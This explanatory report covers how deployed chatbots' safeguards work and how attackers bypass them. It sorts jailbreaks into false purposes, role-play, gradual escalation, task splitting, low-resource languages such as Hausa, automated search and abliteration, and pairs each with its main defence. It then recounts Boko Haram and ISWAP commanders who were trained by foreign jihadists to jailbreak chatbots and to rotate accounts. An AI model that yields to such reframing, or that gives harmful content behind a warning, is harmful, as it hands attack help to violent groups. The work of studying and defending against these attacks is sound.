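# How attackers get deployed chatbots to ignore their safety filters, and how they teach others to do it

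## What protects a chatbot from misuse, and what it means to get past it

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok consists of a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text how to continue whatever a user types, and a service through which the public uses it. The provider, the company that runs the service, sets rules for what the chatbot may help with. The large American providers, for instance, forbid help with violent attacks. The model often has the knowledge to give forbidden help anyway, because it had to learn subjects such as chemistry to be able to teach them, so the rules have to be enforced. A safeguard is any measure that stops a chatbot from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Since 2023, armed groups, hackers and official testers have all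 gotten commercial chatbots to give help that the providers meant to withhold.

Providers expect some safeguards to be bypassed, so they use several layers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, "designs safeguards on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated", according to a company statement in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Most commercial chatbots have three layers: the model's own training, separate programs that check the traffic, and action against accounts.

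### Three layers between a request and an answer

A model that has only learned to continue text has no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers add one in later training. People or other AI systems rate the model's replies to harmful requests, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make highly rated replies, in this case refusals, more likely. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on detecting misuse of Google's model, describes this training as the first line of defence but not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. The trained model has a strong tendency to refuse, but changing the wording or setting of a request can overcome it.

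The trained model works from the current conversation, which consists of the latest message, the earlier ones, and any standing instructions from the provider. The earlier messages can strongly affect its answer. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reprinted a chatbot's refusal to say where to buy knives in a certain city. Taken alone, this was a question about shopping, but the chatbot cited the user's previous questions, which had moved from revenge on bullies to school stabbings to the map of a particular school.

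The second layer is the classifier, a separate model that checks a chatbot's inputs or outputs and can block them. Classifiers are now standard on the most capable commercial models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several at once, each checking for a different kind of harm during the conversation. When one detects a likely violation, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. Some classifiers are designed to read one message at a time and others a whole conversation, according to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026). A classifier that reads single messages would have let the question about knives through.

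Classifiers also block some harmless messages. Nearly all traffic is harmless, and Pramod and colleagues note that a company can tolerate blocking only a small fraction of it by mistake. Somebody therefore has to set a threshold for how suspicious a message must look before the classifier blocks it, and some harmful messages will fall below any workable threshold. Outsiders mostly cannot tell where the threshold is. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that providers document, records one set of classifiers whose weights and thresholds are proprietary. It also shows that the second layer can differ between products built on the same model, because OpenAI gives outside developers a framework for checking inputs and outputs but leaves the rules to them.

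The third layer is enforcement against customers' accounts. A provider can warn an account holder, or suspend or close the account, and it can draw on evidence gathered over weeks. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and examines the summaries together, which can reveal conduct that looks like a violation only when many interactions are considered. Businesses that build on Claude can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets Anthropic trace violations more precisely, according to its *API Safeguards Tools*. Anthropic's *Safeguards*, an index of help pages, also lists identity verification and a verification programme for cybersecurity work. This layer covers the longest period, but action often comes late, and a person who has lost one account may try to open another.

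Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sorts safeguards into three groups in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The first group keeps users from getting harmful output out of a system, and includes both training and classifiers. The second keeps users out of the system. The third maintains the safeguards, since one that was adequate on release day can fail once new jailbreaks circulate.

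The layers can judge a user's intent only from text and account records, and people can lie in both. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, says in *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025) that misuse is possible because generative AI "cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious instructions". FedScoop reported that Kevin Walsh, a GAO official who later presented the office's tests of chatbots, told an interviewer that current technology cannot work out why someone is asking a question.

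The purpose a user states can affect whether a chatbot complies. Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based organisation that works against terrorist activity online, put 627 requests that an attack planner might make to 134 models. Users who declared themselves terrorists got a usable response in just under 2 percent of cases, and users who said they were safety researchers got one in 16.9 percent, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). Claiming to be a researcher usually failed, but it raised the success rate almost ninefold and takes no effort.

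That sensitivity serves a purpose, since safety researchers, chemistry teachers and crime novelists can have legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous subjects. Under OpenAI's published guidance, a model should refuse a user who appears to be planning something illicit, although it could properly give the same information to someone in a different situation. This rule is sensible for honest users, but it gives dishonest users a reason to present the same request under a harmless purpose or identity. This is reframing, one of several general kinds of bypass. Account records can also mislead. SpaceXAI, the provider of Grok, told GAO that paid accounts based in the United States carry a lower risk profile than free or foreign ones, but GAO's investigators had used paid American accounts.

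### Refusals, partial answers and missing rules

Suppose a restaurant puts a chatbot on its website and instructs it to keep the recipe for the house sauce secret. A guest asks for the recipe. If the chatbot declines and offers the opening hours instead, the reply is a refusal because it supplies none of the protected content. If the chatbot says the recipe is confidential but then lists every ingredient with its quantity, the reply is hedged compliance, which opens like a refusal but supplies the content anyway. The chatbot might also name the ingredients but leave out the quantities. The owner would count that as a leak, and a decent cook could probably work out the rest, but the reply doesn't fit well in a tally that records only refusals and compliance.

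The result therefore depends on how a tester detects refusals. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide to testing chatbot applications, describes several methods. The simplest is to search replies for phrases like "I cannot" and "I am sorry", but this would score the full recipe with its polite opening as a refusal. A trained refusal detector or a second language model acting as judge can do better, though it also needs a definition that covers replies between refusal and full compliance. Tech Against Terrorism counts hedged compliance as a separate category for this reason. A chatbot that refuses in one reply and gives in three messages later is a different case, because the first reply did withhold the content.

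The restaurant example also shows how a bypass differs from a missing safeguard. A guest who is refused the sauce recipe and then gets it by posing as the new cook has bypassed a safeguard. But if the owner never thought to protect the dessert recipe, a guest who gets it just by asking hasn't bypassed anything.

Two investigations from 2026 show the difference between bypassing a safeguard and getting help without needing to bypass one. For GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), investigators questioned Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini about attacks. In every case their prompts triggered safeguards, such as denials, the removal of information or account suspension, and the investigators bypassed them. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports a pilot in which Tech Against Terrorism asked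 each question once, without following up or trying again after a refusal. Many models still helped, because for much of that material the safeguard was absent or too weak to prevent an answer.

Providers need to make a bypassed safeguard harder to get around, whereas fixing a missing one requires noticing a subject they had overlooked. Some cases are hard to classify as one or the other. *Guardrails Under Test* describes its prompts as free of jailbreaks, yet some of them stated a research purpose, and a false research purpose that turns a refusal into an answer is a jailbreak by the definition used here. Hedged compliance, in which the model warns about the request but still answers it, is also hard to classify. The warning suggests that the model's training had some effect, but the user gets the content without any effort.

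Some requests should not trigger any safeguard. The Indian Express reported interviews in which former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, described asking chatbots how to jump a motorcycle over a gap. A stunt rider might ask the same thing, so no refusal training or classifier could have caught the question from its content. Only the surrounding conversation or the account's history might have revealed the purpose.

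Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters for anyone to run or alter. A person who runs such a model on private hardware faces no provider's classifier and has no account to lose. The only protection left is the first layer, the model's own refusals, and this can also be removed. An abliterated model is an open-weight model that somebody has altered so that it no longer refuses, which means its users don't need a jailbreak.

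### Attackers, coaches and testers

The documented cases involve three groups. One is attackers, who want the chatbot's help for themselves and misrepresent who they are or why they want it. For example, hackers told a chatbot they were security professionals.

Some attackers coach others to get past a chatbot's safeguards. Boko Haram defectors told Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, about organised training sessions, often led by members of Islamic State. According to The Indian Express, common topics included how to manage an account, get useful answers and evade safety restrictions. A provider's safeguards can't detect lessons taught in person, so the provider sees only apparently unrelated customers who have become better at phrasing their requests. Closing one student's account doesn't stop the teacher from training others.

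Testers pose as attackers to find out what they can get a chatbot to reveal. In a covert test, such as GAO's, they act as ordinary or malicious users without telling the provider. A covert tester should look the same to the provider as an attacker, which makes the test realistic. If the provider suspends the tester in time, the safeguard has worked. In GAO's test, one company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not establish whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

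Testers and real attackers leave different evidence. Testers have complete transcripts but don't intend to hurt anyone. Real attackers clearly do, but much of what the public knows about their chats comes from memory or from companies with a reputation to protect.

### What a successful jailbreak leaves unproved

The answer may be wrong. A chatbot that was never given the sauce recipe can still write a plausible one, so a guest who talks it out of its secrecy may get a made-up recipe. *Guardrails Under Test* makes the same point about weapons: "confident nonsense carries no uplift". Checking whether an answer is correct takes separate work. GAO used research, site visits and outside experts to assess its plans and judged them largely viable, but one plan named a date that matched no scheduled event and others relied on inaccurate maps, IBTimes UK reported. The investigators did not test every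 instruction. Large benchmarks mostly grade the reply itself. In its test of more than 130 models, Tech Against Terrorism failed any model that gave one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026).

A jailbreak can produce a correct answer without providing any uplift, meaning help beyond what the user could easily find by web search. If a restaurant's chatbot is tricked into revealing a sauce recipe that the restaurant has already printed in a cookbook, the jailbreak worked but the uplift is zero. To measure uplift, Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) planned studies comparing what bad actors could do with a model to what they could do with existing tools such as internet search. Tech Against Terrorism automated a version of this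 comparison. It ran equivalent web searches, gathered what a competent person would find in a comparable time, and graded the difference between those results and the model's answers.

GAO made no such comparison, and Anthropic objected to the omission. GAO conceded in its summary that the information "wasn't new" and said the danger was speed, since the chatbots assembled it into plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". That would be real uplift, because saving a planner two months helps even if every fact was public. But GAO also said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work, so the "weeks or months" is an estimate. Anthropic was right about the gap in the evidence, but that gap does not show that there was no uplift. *Guardrails Under Test* also argues that looking for one decisive disclosure misses the small corrections and encouragements that add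 up over a long exchange. That seems plausible for a lone plotter, and single-question tests cannot measure it.

Lastly, a user who gets an answer may not act on it. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO's investigators assembled the plans partly from outside sources and their own experience, and that GAO acknowledged a real attack's success would depend on circumstances beyond what the platforms supplied. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) treats a chatbot's refusal as one defence with others behind it, most of them unfinished. Aaron Zelin of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy found that suspected Islamic State supporters in the United States and Western Europe had asked ChatGPT about targets and methods, but that none of those inquiries had led to a successful plot. The Boko Haram defectors, by contrast,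 said that fighters took chatbot advice into the field. Google, whose experts reviewed the research on the defectors' accounts, replied that the responses were not specific or detailed enough to result in misuse.

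## The general kinds of bypass

Every safeguard rests on assumptions about how people will use a chatbot, and a jailbreak works when one of those assumptions is false. A safeguard that depends on users telling the truth about themselves fails when they lie, and more refusal training in other languages will not fix that. Sorting techniques by the assumption they break therefore helps show which defence could stop them. Surveys often sort by method instead. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides jailbreak attacks into seven classes, including those written by other language models and those that take several rounds of conversation.

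| Kind of bypass | Assumption behind the safeguard | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| False purpose or identity | Users describe themselves truthfully | Refuse regardless of purpose, or verify identity |
| Fiction and role-play | A harmless setting means harmless content | Check the finished reply |
| Gradual escalation | Each message makes sense alone | Check the whole conversation |
| Splitting a task | One conversation shows the whole task | Link conversations and accounts |
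| Unusual encodings or languages | Training in plain English carries over | Train on more languages, or translate before checking |
| Automated search | Attackers give up after a few attempts | Detect repeated attempts |
| Removing refusals | Users cannot change the model | Leave dangerous knowledge out before release |

Attackers often combine these methods. GAO's investigators used role-play, encoded requests, false purposes and gradual escalation, according to Homeland Security Newswire. The same methods work on different companies' chatbots partly because the companies train their models in similar ways.

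### False purposes and fictional settings

Reframing exploits both a chatbot's inability to check who is asking and its trained tendency to be helpful and follow instructions. Xu and colleagues attribute the success of manipulative framing to that tendency. In a benchmark of terrorist requests put to 27 models, reframing raised the success rate from 17 to 42 percent.

A provider can train its model to refuse requests on the most dangerous subjects regardless of the user's stated purpose, but then a toxicologist gets the same refusal as a poisoner. The alternative is to verify who the user is, as Anthropic does for some cybersecurity work. Verification excludes honest people who can't supply the documents, and it doesn't reveal what a verified person intends to do. The benchmark result suggests that unverified claims still changed many models' answers in 2026.

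A fictional setting changes how a request looks, but the reply may contain the same information. Instructions that work in reality still work when a character in a novel recites them, so a safeguard that responds mainly to the setting will miss them.

Role-play was the first kind of jailbreak to become popular. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users began to share prompts that asked it to play a character free of its usual rules. *Do Anything Now* (2023), named after the best known of these characters, was the first systematic study of jailbreak prompts that users had shared. The researchers collected 1,405 prompts from four platforms and identified 131 communities behind them. Of the 803 accounts that had created or shared prompts, 28 had kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Models that refused a plainly worded forbidden question often answered it when a jailbreak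 prompt was added, and the most effective prompts succeeded almost every time.

*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) summarises an early survey by Liu and colleagues, which found three main strategies in jailbreak prompts: pretending, diverting the model's attention to another task, and claiming the authority to lift its restrictions. The most effective prompts usually combined pretending with something else.

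Those success rates are now out of date. *Do Anything Now* already reported that OpenAI and other companies were acting against the shared prompts. When thousands of people copy a prompt, providers have a fixed pattern to look for, and Xu and colleagues note that prompts designed by people tend to reuse the same structures. Classifiers can now also check the finished reply, regardless of the story around it. Copying an old prompt is therefore much less likely to work than it was in 2023, but GAO's use of role-play in 2026 suggests that the underlying weakness remains.

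To check replies, the provider has to run another model, which adds expense and delay. The check can also block a novelist's realistic scene as if it were a real plan.

### Gradual escalation and divided tasks

A conversation can move from a harmless subject to a dangerous one in steps so small that no single message looks alarming. Like the question about knives, each step will get past a classifier that reads messages one at a time. The model's own training can also fail to make it refuse, because each request goes only slightly beyond what the model has already answered.

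Marx and Dunaiski tested seven commercial models with 47 harmful single questions and 55 longer conversations, in English and four African languages. Only one model gave harmful answers to more than 10 percent of the single questions in any language, but harmful response rates for the conversations ranged from 52.7 to 83.6 percent in English. These conversation rates probably overstate what a new attempt would achieve today, because the conversations came from a collection of human testers' successful attempts and the models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were old by the time the paper appeared.

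The same experiment shows that attacks succeed more often when a person adapts them to the chatbot's replies. When human testers took over from the fixed scripts, the average success rate across languages rose from 59.8 to 75.8 percent. Marx and Dunaiski attribute the increase to better translation, since native speakers had corrected the machine translation's mistakes. But success also rose by 15 percentage points in English, which needed no translation, so the testers' adjustments must explain at least part of the gain.

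The obvious defence is a classifier that reads the whole conversation. As the conversation grows, the classifier has more text to process and, if the exchange is innocent, more chances to raise a false alarm. A monitor could catch every escalation by raising the alarm at the first message of every conversation, but it would be useless. Pramod and colleagues avoid rewarding this in their benchmark by counting an alarm as correct only if it falls within a set window.

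Even a classifier that reads the whole conversation will fail if the conversation contains only part of the task. An attacker can divide the work into questions that look harmless separately and spread them over several conversations, accounts or providers. Pramod and colleagues define the problem formally. Let $c_i$ be the content of message $i$, and let $h$ be a harmful goal. The messages in a set $I$ are harmful together if

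$$\bigcup_{i \in I} c_i \models h,$$

which means that their combined content achieves $h$. This can hold even when no single $c_i$ does. The monitor also has no complete list of harmful goals to compare the messages with, because nobody can write one in advance.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who get remote jobs under false identities. They ask a chatbot for cover letters and help with interview questions, as any job seeker might. The paper argues that no check on individual prompts can detect the fraud, so a provider has to keep records and look for patterns across separate conversations.

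Such records put every customer's privacy at some risk, including that of honest job seekers whose requests look much like an attacker's. They also cover only one company's service. If an attacker takes half the questions to a competitor, neither company has the whole pattern unless they share data about their users. Benchmarks can compare monitoring methods, but outsiders can't easily tell how well tracking works on real traffic, because only the providers hold the records.

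### Unusual encodings and languages

A model's general training covers many languages and some codes, but its refusal training covers far fewer and relies heavily on English. A request in another language or a code may therefore be clear enough for the model to answer but too different from the safety examples to trigger a refusal.

Most research on this gap concerns low-resource languages, those with little text available for training. Marx and Dunaiski count a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1 percent of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Swahili has tens of millions of speakers but makes up 0.0095 percent of the archive.

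In 2023, translating harmful English prompts into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for high-resource languages, according to a review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*. In an experiment from the same year, GPT-3.5 gave harmful responses to 83 percent of Swahili prompts. When Marx and Dunaiski tried a selection of the same prompts on newer models, no model gave harmful responses to more than 13 percent of the Swahili ones. They concluded that translation alone had become mostly ineffective.

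Their study did not include Hausa, a language spoken mainly in northern Nigeria, Niger and Ghana. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it and six other African languages on a wide range of commercial and open-weight models. They sorted replies into harmful answers, refusals and deflections, meaning replies that missed the point, usually because the model had not understood the request. On average, moving from English to the African languages raised harmful answers only from 15.8 to 17.2 percent. Refusals fell from 78.1 to 62.7 percent. Deflections replaced most of the lost refusals, rising from 6.1 to 20.1 percent.

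The averages hide large differences between models. On 100 harmful prompts translated into Hausa, GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 4 percent, compared with 1 percent in English. One small commercial model went from 2 percent in English to 34 percent in Hausa, while the same company's largest model tested went from 2 to 3 percent. Cheaper models may therefore have much weaker safeguards.

Small differences in these figures mean little, because another language model graded the replies. When native speakers checked a sample, they agreed with the grader on about 70 percent of the Hausa replies.

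Akinode and colleagues also found that prompts with African names, places and institutions produced more harmful answers than direct translations of Western prompts. The local setting explains part of this, and it mattered more than the language for GPT-5.2, whose rate of harmful answers to these prompts was 7 percent in English and 8 percent in Hausa.

Faruna (2026) reports a much more alarming figure in *LSR*: Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90 percent of harmful requests in English and about 40 percent in Hausa. The comparison is weak, partly because it used only 14 prompts per language. The English prompts were also blunt, whereas the Hausa ones had cultural or historical settings, so the test mixed the effect of language with that of reframing. In addition, the scoring searched for English refusal phrases, so it could count a refusal written in Hausa as compliance.

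Two experiments on small open-weight models help to explain the confusion that Akinode and colleagues saw. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) averaged the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text, for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for safe ones. This gave them a direction associated with refusal. They then did the same subtraction in Hausa and measured how much of the English direction it recovered. For directly translated prompts, the figure was about 1 percent in Qwen2.5 and slightly below zero in two other models. The difference between harmful and safe prompts in Hausa therefore had almost nothing to do with the signal that accompanies refusals in English.

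A missing refusal signal in a language gives an attacker little if the model can't produce a useful answer in that language. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) put 500 harmful Hausa prompts to a version of Qwen2.5 and recorded no harmful answers. This was because the model could barely write Hausa; the grader rated 96.2 percent of its replies as low quality.

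This accidental protection will shrink as models improve. Akinode and colleagues saw signs of this in Amharic. On one set of prompts, a newer version of Grok missed the point much less often but gave slightly more harmful answers. Some open-weight models already show fluency without refusals. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language* (2025) describes the model writing long, demeaning stories in Hausa on request, though its examples are of offensive content and it contains little about help with violence.

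Training a model to refuse in Hausa is possible but has side effects. Lemofouet and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 on 3,000 translated examples that people had corrected. The model's refusals became more fluent, but it also refused 40.5 percent of harmless requests, up from 9.6 percent. Adding 7,000 uncorrected machine translations lowered that rate to 24.5 percent. Further training that rewarded preferred replies over rejected ones lowered it to 11 percent but made almost all the refusals low-quality again. No version was safe, helpful and fluent at once. The experiment used one small model, so it doesn't show that a large provider would face the same trade-off.

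Classifiers have a similar language gap. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested published classifiers on prompts in ten African languages, including Hausa. Nearly half of the classifiers scored 53.1 or less at telling harmful prompts from safe ones, on a scale where guessing would score about 50 and 100 is perfect. Some missed harmful prompts, while others flagged too many safe ones. General-purpose commercial models did much better at the same task. In a separate test of how models handled risky requests, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 in the African languages and 98.8 in English, while an older open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 32.2 and 76.0. Azime and colleagues did not test the private classifiers that protect the major chatbots, so how well those work in Hausa remains unknown.

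A provider can also translate a message into English before checking it. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues cites work on detecting abusive text in which this approach beat multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. Translation adds a step to every check and can lose meaning. The team that built the Hausa training set, for example, had to restore harmful intent that machine translation had softened. A provider can similarly decode a message in an unusual encoding before checking it, but only if the system recognises the encoding. Recent research has measured encodings less than languages, although GAO's investigators still used encodings in 2026.

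These studies measure what models do when researchers try to get past a refusal by using Hausa. None of them shows that Boko Haram, or any other armed group, has used Hausa this way.

### Automated search

A safeguard that blocks nearly every harmful request may be good enough against a person who gives up after a few attempts, but software can try thousands of variations and use each reply to choose the next one. If each attempt had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a thousand attempts would be $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, but a search that uses failed attempts to choose later ones can succeed more often than random guessing.

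Early automated attacks often produced strings of text that no person would write. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), a survey, describes 2023 work by Jain and colleagues, who found that simple defences worked well against these attacks. One defence filtered out text that a language model rated as improbable, and another rewrote the input before the model answered it. Attackers found it hard to adapt because each search for an attack string took so much computing.

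That finding is also out of date. Xu and colleagues describe a large class of newer attacks that use one language model to write and refine prompts for another. These prompts can read like ordinary prose, so a filter for strange text has little to detect. Akinode and colleagues found that an automated attack raised success rates in their African-language tests, though many replies still didn't address the request.

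Providers can make the search slower and less informative. Xu and colleagues explain that some attacks rely on diagnostic information, such as the probabilities a model assigns to possible words, because it shows whether an attempt came close. Providers can hide this information, but honest developers then lose a useful tool. They can also limit or suspend accounts that send many similar requests after refusals, but this slows legitimate safety testing, and attackers can spread their attempts over several accounts. Xu and colleagues found far fewer studies of defences than of attacks, which they attribute partly to attackers needing only one method that works.

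### Removing refusals from open-weight models

Abliteration changes the model itself, unlike the other kinds of bypass. Oppong and colleagues cite earlier research that linked refusal to a single direction in a model's activations. If refusal depends on one direction, a person can remove the refusals without destroying what the model knows.

Refusals can also weaken by accident. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues cites an experiment in which training safe models on a new language, using only harmless text, weakened their safeguards. A team that adapts an open-weight model for African users could cause the same damage.

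Ordinary jailbreak tests don't measure this risk. In Akinode and colleagues' English tests, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B refused 93.4 percent of harmful requests, more than any commercial model in the comparison. But the researchers tested the model as released, so the score doesn't show how often an altered copy would refuse. Xu and colleagues also assume in their survey that the attacker cannot retrain the model.

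The developer can't apply classifiers or account bans to a privately run copy, so its main defence comes before release. It can leave the most dangerous material out of the training data, so that an altered model can provide less of it. This makes the model less useful for legitimate work on the same subjects, and if the developer overlooks something, it can't recall copies already downloaded.

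## Islamic State trainers and Boko Haram commanders, 2023 to 2025

Former members of Boko Haram said that foreign jihadists came to their camps and taught selected commanders to use chatbots, including how to get past refusals. Antonia Juelich interviewed them in northeast Nigeria for *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a 93-page study that the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published on 10 July 2026. The study provides the fullest evidence on whether an armed group has learned these methods and who taught it, which researchers' experiments with chatbots can't show.

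Boko Haram's insurgency is in its 17th year and has killed more than 35,000 people, according to Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*. The group's two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with Islamic State, and JAS. Juelich interviewed former members of both.

Their accounts contradicted what most specialists believed at the time. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, had described African terrorist groups' use of AI as emerging and unsophisticated, and cited ISWAP's use of it to edit videos and written messages. Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* explains that researchers had mostly relied on what such groups posted in forums and on Telegram. That method finds propaganda but would miss a commander's private questions to a chatbot.

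### The interviews

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Juelich's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. Some outlets give earlier dates, and Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) places most of the interviews in 2023 and 2024, which is closer to the period the interviewees described than to when they were interviewed.

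The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists whose involvement had ended in 2024, according to ADF Magazine, which covers security in Africa. But former members also described training sessions held as late as 2025. If all the interviewees had left by the end of 2024, their accounts of the 2025 sessions must be second-hand, so the evidence for 2023 and 2024 is firmer.

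Former members of a jihadist group have good reasons not to discuss its weapons with a stranger. Juelich said the interviews were possible because she had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, and that building trust still took a lot of effort. Her doctoral thesis, *Turbulence and Stability* (2024), was about civilians' cooperation with the insurgency. That background should help her recognise an implausible story, and interviewing people more than once let her return to unclear points.

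### The training sessions

Foreign operatives introduced ISWAP to AI around 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. One former commander said "the white guys" had taught them, meaning lighter-skinned men from Libya, France and Arab countries. Modern Ghana also mentions instructors from Iraq, Afghanistan and North African countries besides Libya.

It is unclear how closely Islamic State's leadership directed these men. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* attributes the training to Islamic State itself. HSToday refers more cautiously to outside jihadist contacts, including operatives linked to Islamic State. The students may not know who sent their teachers, even if they know where the teachers came from.

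Former ISWAP members described repeated training sessions held between 2023 and 2025. One brought together about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory. According to NDTV's *God Helped Us, So Will AI*, the trainers gathered senior people in a room and used a projector to show how a chatbot worked. Trainers explained how to phrase requests and jailbreak the models.

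The trainers also equipped the commanders to carry on without them. They supplied laptops with encryption software and virtual private networks, which can hide where a user is connecting from, and set up accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. The trainers stayed available afterwards, and trained users could ask their contacts abroad for help when a chatbot refused a request.

This support addressed more than one layer of protection. Better phrasing works against a model's refusals and against classifiers, while spare accounts help a group keep its access after a provider bans one. Someone who had only read about a jailbreak could still lose access through a single ban.

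Islamic State supporters also share advice about chatbots online, but a trainer, unlike a written tip, can adapt when a provider changes its safeguards. In the experiment by Marx and Dunaiski, people who adjusted their messages to a chatbot's replies got harmful answers more often than fixed scripts did. A trainer with several groups of students could also pass on one group's lessons to the others, although the accounts don't establish that this happened.

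All of this depends on internet access in a war zone. *FG Intensifies Efforts to Cut Off Terrorism Financing* (Aleke, 2026) reports a statement by Nigeria's defence ministry that in May 2026 its troops intercepted more than 400 Starlink satellite internet devices belonging to terrorist networks in the northeast. If the ministry is right, armed groups in the region had plenty of connections by then. We can't tell from the seizure what the groups used the devices for, and it happened after the period Juelich's interviewees described.

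Former members of JAS said that they had also received AI training, but through different jihadist contacts. A skill that several networks could already teach would be harder to disrupt than a single Islamic State programme. Juelich concluded that knowledge of AI was spreading between armed groups through the same channels that had long spread weapons skills, drone knowledge and battlefield tactics. Two factions in one country are weak evidence for such a general claim. She has called for research into whether other Islamic State affiliates, groups linked to al-Qaeda and non-jihadist armed groups have adopted AI in the same way.

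### The AI units

Both factions set up specialist AI units, according to the former members. The units worked behind the front line, where they put questions to chatbots, turned the replies into advice for the chain of command, and trained commanders. Lower-ranking fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves, so they passed questions up to a commander or a member of the unit, who consulted a chatbot and sent back an answer.

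One former JAS commander described a unit of 23 people who worked in a solar-powered room. NDTV reports that the units included engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers. Such people are more likely than a novice to notice when a chatbot has made something up, which gave the units some protection against wrong answers. Their expertise also makes the chatbots' contribution harder to judge, since a good result may have come more from the specialist than from the chatbot.

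The units managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, with help from contacts outside Nigeria who were linked to Islamic State. Former members named six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

Juelich told the news agency AFP that the factions had "really institutionalised" AI, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. A unit shares devices, subscriptions and methods among its members and can train replacements, so the practice does not depend on one person who could die or defect. The commanders and specialists who left and later spoke to Juelich would not have taken the capability with them.

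The arrangement also affects what a provider can observe. A trained operator asks questions on behalf of many others, so a frightened or careless fighter never gets the chance to type something incriminating. But the whole faction's questions come from a few accounts, which should make the pattern easier to notice if the provider examines each account's full history and the unit doesn't keep spreading its questions over new accounts.

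### How the units dealt with refusals

The chatbots refused some requests, including those about weapons, explosives, military information and attack planning, but former members described these refusals as manageable. One way around them was to give a false purpose. Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks*, which relays reporting by the New York Times, says the group disguised dangerous requests as legitimate projects. This reframing works for the group, as it does for anyone else, because the chatbot can't check the story.

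If a chatbot still refused, selected users could ask the external trainers for help. If a provider blocked an account or it became risky to use, they switched to another. A ban might not have hindered them much, since it applies at only one company and they had subscriptions with several.

A person acting alone may give up when a chatbot refuses a request, but a member of a unit could ask a colleague or trainer to solve the problem.

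"Boys that have received extensive training bypass the restrictions," one former commander said. His remark suggests that people without such training bypassed them less often, so the safeguards probably had some effect. To get past them, the factions had to rely on trainers, spare accounts and dedicated staff, all of which took money or effort. The factions were evidently willing to provide these, but a smaller group or a lone plotter might not be able to.

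One former member told Juelich that there was nothing they hadn't received an answer on. This seems unlikely to be literally true, because it would mean that every refused request eventually succeeded. He may have been boasting, or he may not have known about the failures. Juelich's own claim is narrower. ADF Magazine quotes her as writing that users had circumvented "some safeguards".

Many of the group's questions may not have needed a jailbreak. Some concerned general or dual-use information, which has both peaceful and military uses. Others were about explosives design, weapons use and attack planning, which safeguards are supposed to block. Nobody outside the group and the providers can say how many questions were of each kind. A former fighter who remembers "bypassing" a chatbot could be describing a real jailbreak, a warning followed by an answer, or a question the chatbot would have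 answered however he phrased it.

### What the group used chatbots for

Former members said they used AI before operations to identify captured equipment, fix weapons, improve explosives, plan attacks and organise surveillance. During operations, they consulted it on changes of tactics. NDTV describes one case in which a commander uploaded battlefield footage to ChatGPT and used its analysis to send new instructions to the fighters. After attacks failed, the group used AI to work out why.

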